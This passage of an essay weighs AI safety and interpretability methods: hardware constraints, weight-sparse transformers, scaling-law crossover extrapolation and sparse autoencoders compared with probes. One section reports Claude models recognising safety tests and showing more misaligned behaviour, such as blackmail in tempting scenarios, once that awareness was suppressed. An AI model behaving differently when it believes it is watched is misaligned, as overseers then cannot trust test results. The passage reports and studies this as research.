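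The 2012 ImageNet competition came close to meeting all three conditions. Bengio and LeCun had explained five years earlier why convolutional networks should do well on objects that vary in position, size and background. Other people had chosen the photographs and categories, and recognising ordinary objects was clearly useful. The rival teams had prepared their own entries. The earlier NORB experiments were less fair to the baseline, because the support vector machine received only raw pixels as input.

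A method that loses under these conditions could still win elsewhere, but its advocates would need a new reason to expect that. If they keep naming new tasks and the method keeps losing, their explanations start to look like the revisions that Lakatos thought characteristic of a degenerating research programme, and funders should give each new explanation less weight than the one before.

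## How hardware and software decide which method wins

Muon lost on language in the comparison of optimisers at equal training time, partly because nobody had yet written fast software for its calculations. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that accidents like this have shaped much of computing. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

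Hooker's earliest case is the analytical engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Suitable electronics arrived about a century later, and engineers had to rediscover many of his ideas.

Hooker's main example is the long wait before most researchers accepted deep neural networks. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying matrices, which requires a huge number of simple multiplications that a computer can do in any order. The ordinary processors of the time handled varied instructions well but worked through them more or less one by one, fetching data from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers developed for video games and films, do thousands of simple multiplications at once. Researchers began using them for neural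 networks in the 2000s. She compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats, with one a year later that solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Software also made neural networks harder to work on. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn Lisp or Prolog, which suit programs that reason by logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so most people working on them used low-level languages. Convenient tools such as Torch appeared only in the 2000s.

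Hardware seems to explain why deep networks took so long to succeed better than it explains why they beat kernel methods. GPUs also help kernel methods, because filling in a kernel matrix is mostly matrix multiplication. The NORB experiment suggests that more computing power would not have closed the gap between kernel methods and deep networks. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how any idea would have done on different hardware.

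### Capsule networks

Hooker's modern example is the capsule network. Each capsule outputs a vector instead of the single number that a unit in an ordinary network outputs. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is in the image, and its direction represents properties such as position and size. Capsules for parts, such as an eye or a mouth, predict the outputs of capsules for whole objects, such as a face. A procedure called routing then strengthens the connections from the part capsules to a whole-object capsule when their predictions for it agree.

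*Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) reports that the operations in capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and similar chips. The software for those chips relies on a small set of hand-tuned routines for common operations, which did not include capsule operations. Some tools could generate new routines automatically, but when Barham and Isard tried them on an ordinary convolution, one result was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. Their best option was to build capsule operations from existing routines, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary.

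Capsule networks had a real disadvantage, but it probably isn't why they failed. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 versions for *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*. In a typical network with 16 capsules in each intermediate layer, only about seven in the third layer and six in the fourth were ever active. Capsules in the second and third layers sent their output, on average, to fewer than two of the 16 capsules above them, whatever the image showed. The networks weren't assembling parts into objects differently for each image, as they were supposed to. Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute the inactive capsules to a training signal that shrinks as it passes back through the layers, which a faster chip would not change.

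They also report that the best capsule network classified about 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a single guess, when the best other networks managed about 90%. Some researchers did work on the hardware. *CapsAcc* presents a complete chip design for running capsule networks, tested on MNIST. Slow experiments may have kept researchers from finding a better version, but many groups tried, and several found that routing, the central idea, gave no benefit.

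### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are a more promising safety method but have a worse hardware problem. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit connects to thousands of others and is hard to understand on its own. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

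They then looked for circuits, the parts of a model that perform a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model's error below a set level. They removed a unit by freezing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

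One circuit closes a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention step copies the kind to the end of the text. Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

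Making more of a model's weights zero, while keeping the total number the same, gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the whole model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of the same capability, both to train and to run.

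### Which costs better chips would remove

Sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, run inefficiently partly because chips are built for dense arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its matrix-multiplication circuits and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. The fast circuits work on solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a chip that multiplies whole blocks wastes 999 of every 1,000 multiplications.

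The alternative is to use the slower circuits to multiply only the nonzero weights. Going by the two speeds alone, this should be faster whenever fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero (60 ÷ 989). Gao and colleagues found that it was faster below 1%. The difference is probably due to the time spent fetching scattered numbers from memory. The chips also have a shortcut for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four, but it at most doubles the speed.

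Unfinished software also adds to the compute needed. The training procedure still calculates updates for all the weights, including those it is about to set to zero, and the optimiser keeps records for all of them. Many units also stop responding to any input during training, which wastes more compute. Gao and colleagues had ideas for faster routines but left most of them out, because rebuilding their code would have slowed the research. They think these problems are solvable.

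A better chip would not close all of the efficiency gap between sparse and dense models. A chip built for dense models moves large blocks of numbers along fixed paths, while a chip built for sparse models has to send each weight separately from memory to the right arithmetic circuit. The wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic circuits. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency, even on hardware designed for them, and that the method will not produce an interpretable frontier model.

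The figure of 100 to 1,000 combines all these overheads, so nobody can tell from it whether sparse models on ideal hardware would need twice as much compute as dense ones or 50 times as much. The answer greatly affects what the method could be used for.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Better hardware would matter less if the small circuits were misleading. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) repeated the main experiment on simple English sentences and also mostly found smaller circuits. Drori then tested a nonsense task: continuing a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". Removing units produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned to do it. Choosing "she" or "he", the sensible version of the task, took about ten nodes. The procedure for finding circuits can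 therefore partly create the behavior it appears to find. Drori blames that procedure and not sparse training, so sparse models may still be easier to understand, but the 16-fold figure is now less certain.

Sparse models have not grown much. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to choose the next step in a computer-checked proof. They had the same depth and width as most of OpenAI's, and even the sparsest kept a tenth of its weights nonzero, or about 42 million. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights and the extra compute as unsolved problems.

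A different kind of sparsity may suit existing chips better. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense but allowed only a few units in each feed-forward layer to be active at once. Their main model, trained on children's stories, used eight of the 8,192 units in each of these layers at a time. To measure how interpretable the units were, they had a language model describe what a unit responds to and then use the description to guess which other texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% by chance.

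That dense model had 1,024 units per layer. The sparse one has to calculate all 8,192 to find the eight largest, but then combines only those eight. It therefore does about four times as many multiplications per layer as the dense model, or eight times if the software doesn't skip the inactive units. Most of the work is dense multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. A fourfold increase in computation is far more practical than a hundredfold one, though the comparison with OpenAI's models is rough because the tasks and the measures of interpretability differ and these models are tiny.

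### Software for reading activations

Methods also differ in what they need from the software that runs a model. Prompting and debate need only text, so anyone can use them through a commercial service. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering need access to the model's activations, which commercial services generally don't provide. People who run open models themselves can get activations from the software they use. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use, can return the activations of every layer. SGLang, which is built to serve many users quickly, has an option to return those of the last layer.

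Exporting activations also produces a lot of data. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 2,304 activations each, so at two bytes per number it produces about 120 kilobytes for every word or piece of a word, while the text itself takes up a few bytes. Running a probe inside the serving system and exporting only its score is much more practical. The company that runs the model can do this, but an outside researcher usually can't.

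Sparse autoencoders also require training a new dictionary of features for each new model. Each 73,728-feature autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has about 340 million weights, so a full set for all 26 layers would have about 8.8 billion, more than three times as many as the model itself. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Human or Not's *OpenAI’s New LLM Exposes the Secrets of How AI Really Works*. A probe also needs retraining for each model, but that takes very little compute.

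Some of this computation may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of a model's own neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. If that holds widely, researchers could trace circuits without training sparse autoencoders, which would help interpretability but remove one of the main reasons for using them.

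### Comparing methods at equal operations

Running time depends on how many operations a method needs and how fast the hardware performs them. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) compares two image classifiers on the same GPU. EfficientNet-B0 needs 0.39 billion operations per image and ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion. EfficientNet-B0 was still slightly slower, at 510 images a second against 536, because the GPU performed ResNet-50's operations about 11 times as fast.

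Researchers should compare a new method with its baseline twice, once with the same number of arithmetic operations and once with the same running time. If the new method loses even with equal operations, slow hardware does not explain the loss. If it wins with equal operations but loses with equal time, the chips or software may be the reason.

The operation count for a sparse model should leave out multiplications by zero. Suppose a dense model does a billion multiplications per word. A sparse model of equal ability has 500 billion weights, but only one in 500 is nonzero, so it also needs a billion. A chip that multiplies every zero would take 500 times as long to run the sparse model. If the best possible chip for scattered weights did a quarter as many operations per second as a dense chip, the sparse model would still take four times as long as the dense one. These figures are invented,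 but measuring the real ones would show how much of the sparse models' disadvantage is permanent.

Operation counts can make a method look faster than it is, because they leave out the time spent moving data. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns against relying on any single measure of efficiency, including running time, which depends on the implementation as well as the method. Lavin (2024) combines the two measures by dividing the shortest time in which a chip could do a model's arithmetic by the time it actually takes. Models in the EfficientNet family scored 5–8%, while Lavin's own design, with software written for it, scored 47–55%. A low score shows that a model takes much longer than its arithmetic requires, but not whether better software could make it faster.

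Poor hardware support does not explain why sparse autoencoders lost to probes. A probe on Gemma-2-2B does 2,304 multiplications per token, while an autoencoder with 73,728 features does about 170 million just to find which features are active. But these are dense multiplications, which GPUs handle best, and the autoencoders lost on accuracy regardless of how long they ran. Poor hardware support would not explain a loss by debate either, because debate runs on ordinary language models.

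### Whether anyone will build the missing tools

When a method passes the test at equal operations, its prospects depend on what hardware or software support it lacks. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million and the time at two to three years, and notes that this makes commercial sense only if people will use the chip for more than three years. A safety method alone is unlikely to justify that investment, and even commercial interest may not be enough. In 2020 Hooker thought it reasonable to expect that the next few generations of chips or software would handle scattered zeros well, since such zeros also help to compress models. Five years later, Gao and colleagues were still working around chips that didn't handle them well.

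Missing software is much easier to supply than missing hardware, and it is getting easier. *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs* (Dao, 2025) covers the use of language models to write the specialised GPU routines that Barham and Isard lacked. Outsiders also build tools. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, has a browser for OpenAI's sparse model. Advocates could reasonably blame poor software in 2019, but those who have blamed it for years without trying to write any deserve less patience.

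One could object that all this is beside the point, because a method that needs hardware nobody will make in time has lost in practice. That is correct for anyone choosing a method to rely on, and they can't count on another accident like the GPU.

But the method may have uses that don't require the hardware. Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that methods too expensive for frontier models can still be steps towards ones that aren't. Without a special chip, Korznikov and colleagues used their small model to test other interpretability methods, since they knew exactly which directions each layer added together. Sparse autoencoders recovered those directions less accurately than transcoders, a related method that predicts a layer's output from its input (average similarity was 0.47 against 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match).

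A sparse model can also help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with translators, called bridges, that convert a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They changed the sparse unit that registers the kind of quotation mark, translated the change, and made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark, though a second experiment worked less well. Gao and colleagues suggest training such a sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far less compute than explaining everything a frontier model does. Nobody has shown that this works for deception, but researchers could try it on the chips they already have.

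## Extrapolating scaling trends to a crossover

Premises 2 and 3 of the argument for continuing are that the new method improves faster with scale than the baseline, and that it catches up early enough to matter. Researchers usually defend these claims by running both methods at a few small scales, fitting a curve to each set of results, and extending the curves until they meet. Small measurement errors can greatly change the scale at which the curves meet.

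### The crossover formula

The usual form for a scaling curve is a power law with a floor,

E(C) = aC^(−b) + e,

where E is the error and C is the scale, such as the amount of compute. The floor e is the error that remains however large C becomes. The rest of the error starts at a and shrinks at a rate set by the exponent b. An exponent of 0.05 means that each tenfold increase in scale removes about 11% of it, and an exponent of 0.10 means about 21%.

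Suppose both floors are zero. The baseline's error is a₁C^(−b₁) and the new method's is a₂C^(−b₂). These are equal when C^(b₂−b₁) = a₂/a₁, so the crossover point is

C* = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(b₂−b₁)).

If we measure C in multiples of today's scale, a₁ and a₂ are today's errors. Suppose the baseline has an error of 0.20 that falls with exponent 0.05, and the new method has an error of 0.30 that falls with exponent 0.10. The ratio of the errors is 1.5 and 1/(0.10 − 0.05) is 20, so the methods cross at 1.5^20, or about 3,300, times today's scale.

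| Scale (today = 1) | Baseline's error | New method's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 0.142 | 0.150 |
| 10,000 | 0.126 | 0.119 |

The crossover comes at about 330 times the present scale if the new method's exponent is 0.12 instead of 0.10, and at about 740,000 times if it is 0.08. These exponents are hard to tell apart. After a tenfold increase in scale, exponents of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 would give errors of 22.8%, 23.8% and 25.0%. On a test with 1,000 cases, chance alone typically moves an error rate in this range by about 1.4 points.

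*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models grows about 4.1-fold a year. If the new method's scale grew at that rate, the three crossovers would come after roughly four, six and ten years. For a company that needs the method within five years, a one-point difference in a small experiment could therefore determine whether premise 3 is true.

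A gap that shrinks in percentage points may never close. If both exponents were 0.05, the new method would always make 1.5 times as many errors as the baseline, but the gap would shrink from 10 points to 8.9 after a tenfold increase in scale. If both error floors are zero, the new method can overtake the baseline only if the ratio of its errors to the baseline's also falls.

### What a floor does

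Now suppose that 0.02 of the new method's error of 0.30 is a floor that greater scale cannot remove, while the baseline still has no floor. The crossover then moves from 3,300 to about 33,000 times the present scale. If the floor is 0.03, the new method takes the lead at about 300,000 times the present scale, and if it is 0.04, the new method never catches up. Any method with a higher floor than the baseline must eventually lose whatever lead it gains, because the baseline's error will fall below that floor, though in this example that takes a scale nobody will ever reach.

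An error floor can come from the test or from the method. If 2% of the test examples are mislabeled, every method has a floor of about 2%. But if a sparse autoencoder discards some of the activations' information about harmful requests, a classifier that uses only its features will have a floor that a probe on the original activations doesn't have.

A floor is hard to estimate from small experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted several curves to separate samples of 128 training runs, on language models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely at those sizes, but their floors varied widely. Extending two curves far enough therefore means comparing their estimated floors, which are the least reliable part of each fit.

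Lourie and colleagues show how much the assumed floor matters by revisiting a dispute over where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer. These layers keep activations at a steady size and can go before each main operation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. The researchers fitted curves to both designs at 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. When they allowed each design its own floor, the curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at a scale beyond any they had tested. When they assumed a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both assumptions predicted the results at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the experiment could not show whether there was a crossover. They chose pre-norm because it scaled better at the sizes they had tested and was much easier to tune.

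It is reasonable to assume that different language models share a floor, because the floor mostly reflects how unpredictable text is. This reasoning doesn't apply to two safety methods that use different information, so their advocates and critics can fit the same results with different floors and reach opposite conclusions.

### Methods whose advantage grew with scale

The best-known example of a growing advantage is that of transformers over LSTMs, an older type of language network. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, closely followed power laws. LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later words less well. A comparison on short passages would have missed most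 of the difference.

Gundlach and colleagues later measured the exponents on small models. After they subtracted a floor of 1.9, the transformer's remaining loss fell with exponent 0.093 and the LSTM's with exponent 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

This is weaker support for losing methods than it may seem. By the crossover formula, the two fitted curves cross at about 10^13 operations, roughly a thousandth of the smallest amount of compute in the fit. The transformer was ahead at every scale in the comparison, and its lead grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues do suggest that some methods may be easy to overlook because they do worse at small scale but would do better at large scale. They also warn that a more thorough search for good settings might have improved the LSTM's curve,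 because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published little about scaling LSTMs.

Their projections show how sensitive real extrapolations are to the scaling exponents. They estimate that all the improvements they studied together made training about 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed to the measured result at 10^16 operations, gives estimates from 485 to 35,860 times.

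Researchers have observed a crossover in image recognition directly, without having to extrapolate. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so it has to learn more from examples. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compared the two after training on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images and on the full set of about 300 million. The convolutional networks did better with the smaller sets but levelled off sooner, and the vision transformers did better with the larger ones.

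*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani et al., 2022) compared ten network designs and found that the best one could change with scale. This is a good reason not to trust a ranking at a single size, but it doesn't particularly favour the methods that are behind, because whenever one method overtakes another, the other loses its lead. If we know only that rankings change with scale, we should also expect some of today's promising trends to reverse.

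### An advantage that may be shrinking

The new optimisers for language models seem to show the opposite trend. In the comparison described earlier, their advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. Wen and colleagues, who ran that comparison, also fitted curves to AdamW and Muon and predicted from them that Muon would be slightly worse at 7 billion parameters when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, Muon still had a lower loss but no longer did better on practical tasks, averaging 66.98% over ten of them compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

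In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that poor settings caused the decline. Researchers can search for the best learning rate on a small model, but they usually have to predict it on a large one. Qiu and colleagues worked out how each optimiser's settings should change as a model grows. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were incorrect.

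Wen and colleagues also predicted the settings for their largest models from a curve fitted to smaller ones. They checked that prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been further from the best ones. Even slight errors would matter, because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute increases. If the exponent is 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 40% difference in compute (2% ÷ 0.05).

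Other studies are also divided. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon got worse as models grew, while a variant called D-Muon did consistently well. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), on models that generate images or video, found that Muon kept its advantage per training step from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but its steps took longer, which cancelled some or all of the time saved. AI companies have used Muon on far larger models, including Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Their use of it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it makes it less likely that Muon falls far behind AdamW soon after 1.2 billion parameters.

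Tuning can even change the direction of a trend. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a modification of Muon that changes how strongly training shrinks the weights over time. When both versions used the same settings, the modified version's lead fell from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte as the models grew from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters. Extrapolating from those results would have predicted a further decline. When Xin tuned both versions at each size, the lead was much smaller but grew with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The study is tiny, with three sizes and mostly one run per setting, so the growth may not continue.

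Poor tuning also distorts curves in a predictable way, because small models are harder to tune than large ones. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of random settings came close to the best possible loss on models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% on models with 134 million. When they tried only four settings per size, they saw no power law, and they needed about 256 to fit an accurate one.

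Bad settings make a method look worse than it is today and can also exaggerate how much it improves with scale. This is a problem for immature methods in particular. Suppose bad settings add five points to a new method's error on the smallest model but only one point on the largest. Four points of its apparent improvement then come from the settings mattering less, and its fitted curve is too steep. The curve will therefore put the crossover too early, or may predict one that never happens.

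### Breaks and practical tasks

Even perfectly measured trends can change. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes scaling curves as a series of power laws joined at breaks, where the exponent changes. Suppose the new method in the worked example has a break at 100 times the present scale, where its exponent drops from 0.10 to 0.03. Its error at that point is 0.19, compared with the baseline's 0.16. The baseline improves faster from then on, so the new method never catches up, even though extrapolating from the results before the break would have put the crossover at 3,300 times the present scale.

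The paper reports that its formula extrapolates quite accurately. But the formula has three constants plus three more for every break, so a curve with one break has six. Most comparisons of safety methods cover far too few scales to estimate that many. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past results is weak evidence that it will predict new ones.

Breaks in a scaling trend can also help a new method. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that many curves stay almost flat at first and only later start to follow a power law. A method that has barely improved so far may therefore start improving much faster, but its advocates need an independent reason to expect the change, such as a model becoming able to follow the arguments in a debate.

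Most of these curves also describe a language model's loss, but people use safety methods for particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing results and found that performance on practical tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

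Prediction has since improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others. It therefore trains a neural network to predict performance from the loss on individual tokens, without assuming any particular curve. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, 44% less than those of a widely used formula. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but not for predicting which of two methods will be ahead when their projected scores are a point apart.

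*LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relationship between a model's training loss and its loss on other tests depends mainly on its training data. If safety methods behave similarly, a trend measured on one company's models may not hold for another's. A smooth curve for an intermediate quantity also doesn't guarantee better results on the final task. Sparse autoencoders, for example, reconstruct activations more accurately as they grow, but that alone does not show that they will catch more harmful requests.

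### What to put on the horizontal axis

The same experiment can show a new method catching up with a baseline or falling behind it, depending on whether scale is measured by model size, training data or compute. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of optimisers like Muon grew with the amount of training data but shrank with model size. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, convolutional networks beat vision transformers when training data were scarce, but vision transformers generally did better at equal compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers that reuse their weights did slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but used more compute per parameter.

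Researchers can plot a safety method's performance against the compute used for the method itself, such as for training a sparse autoencoder. This shows what a company would gain by putting more compute into the method while the model it inspects stays the same. They can also plot performance against the size of the inspected model, which helps predict whether the method will still work on the next generation of models.

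These two trends can cancel out. Suppose a method's error falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in its own compute, but rises by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the size of the model. If both grow tenfold, the error is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so it stays the same. A graph of error against the method's own compute would then show progress that people using the method on each new model would not see.

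For debate and other forms of oversight, the most relevant quantity is probably the capability gap, meaning how much more capable the overseen system is than the overseer. An experiment that scales both together may leave this gap unchanged and so could miss the problem the method is supposed to solve. With human judges, the gap keeps growing because only the debaters improve from one generation to the next. A developer can upgrade an AI judge, so the gap then depends on how far the developer's most trusted model trails its most capable one.

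Some research on oversight already uses this axis, but doing so requires measuring the capability of both sides on the same scale. General benchmarks may be a poor choice because they test whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can mislead a judge. Two debaters with the same score could differ greatly in how hard they are to oversee.

The scaling axis should be whatever will change between the experiment and the method's intended use. If the method's compute and the size of the inspected model will both grow, researchers need to vary them separately. Testing three levels of each would require nine experiments per method instead of three, which is still feasible on small models.

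### The baseline's own trend

People sometimes underestimate how much scale a new method needs to catch up with a baseline, because they compare its projected error with the baseline's present error even though the baseline is improving too. In the worked example, the new method reaches the baseline's present error of 0.20 at about 58 times the present scale, but it doesn't catch up with the improving baseline until 3,300 times.

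The choice of baseline also affects how fast progress seems to be. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. As these models get larger, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A new safety method could similarly gain steadily on an old version of its baseline while making no progress against the current one.

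A baseline can also get worse as models become more capable. This may be happening to behavioural tests of alignment, in which researchers put a model in a tempting situation and see whether it misbehaves. In the earlier example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Someone extrapolating from the 0% would have expected later models to be safe too.

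Anthropic describes the experiments in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that the model's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. They became active, for example, when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed such representations by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

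The true rate of misaligned behaviour may not have been 8%. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, and it may not have completely removed the model's awareness of being tested. Fortune (2025) reports that outside testers at Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rates of deception they had measured. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that awareness was probably not the main reason for the model's better results, because the model also improved in situations that could easily have come up in ordinary use, where it could not have known that it was being tested.

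Later system cards suggest that the problem has continued. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results from an older set of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was being tested. Because the tests were variations on three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model usually recognised them even when it didn't say so.

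In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, describes significant awareness of being tested that the model does not always put into words. Researchers therefore can't measure this awareness just by counting how often a model mentions being tested.

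Models are clearly becoming more aware of being tested, but there is much less evidence that behavioural tests are becoming less accurate at the same rate. If they are, a new method could overtake them without improving. Suppose the baseline's error starts at 0.20 and grows by 10% with every tenfold increase in model size. A new method whose error stays at 0.30 would have the lower error after models had grown about 18,000-fold.

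This would only help if the new method held up better. A model that recognises a test may have different activations during it, so a probe trained on test data could also fail in real use. Researchers would have to measure how well both methods work as models get better at recognising tests. In the meantime, the Sonnet 4.5 experiments are a good reason to combine the two, since steering exposed behaviour that the tests alone had missed.

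### What a credible extrapolation must report

Anyone who projects a crossover should report at least the following:

- **The axis:** what they scaled up, what they held fixed, and why that matches how people will use the method.
- **The individual results:** the scores of both methods at every scale, with repeated runs to show how much they vary by chance. A power law with a floor has three unknown constants and can fit almost any three results, so three scales are too few to test it.
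- **The tuning:** how many settings they tried for each method at each scale, and how they chose settings for the sizes too large to search.
- **The floors:** where the crossover falls if the methods share a floor, if each has its own, and if the new method's is higher. If a reasonable assumption removes the crossover, they should say so.
- **The range:** the earliest and latest crossovers that fit the data, in years as well as multiples of scale, including the possibility that there is none.
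- **The task:** whether the curve shows performance on the real safety task or on a substitute such as loss.

They should also hold back the largest scale they can reach, publish a prediction for it, and only then run the experiment. In the worked example, nobody could check the crossover at 3,300 times the present scale. But the same curves predict that a tenfold increase in scale will shrink the gap from 10 points to 6, whereas equal exponents would leave it at 8.9. A test with 10,000 cases could easily distinguish these two predictions.

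## Sparse autoencoders against probes, prompting and finetuning

In early 2025, three groups compared sparse autoencoders with simple baselines on practical tasks, and the baselines did better in almost every comparison. Until then, researchers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths,

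z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activations,

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the widely used JumpReLU design, each feature has its own threshold, and σ keeps any strength above it and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, which researchers collectively call a dictionary. To get one feature's strength, the encoder does much the same calculation as a probe, so Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a large set of unlabelled probes.

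Researchers hoped that the features sparse autoencoders learn without labels would match the concepts the model uses. If they do, a classifier built on a few of these features should be less likely than an ordinary probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that reconstruction error fell predictably, along power laws, as autoencoders grew, but it was unclear whether the features also became more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose main experiments used autoencoders with about 16,000 to a million features, later found that the number of features had little effect on how well they detected concepts. Allowing more features to be active at once did help, which is in slight tension with the method's assumption that a few are enough.

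### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders in conditions that gave the method the best chance of helping. An ordinary probe already works well with plenty of clean examples, so they cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped the labels on up to half of the examples. If an autoencoder's features already correspond to concepts, a classifier should need less evidence to find the relevant ones. The five baselines were logistic regression (the standard probe), regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

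When examples were scarce or one class was rare, giving the imagined practitioner autoencoder probes as an extra option did not improve results on average, even though the practitioner chose them for up to 40 of the 113 tasks. With flipped labels, the validation data were unreliable too, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and found no meaningful advantage.

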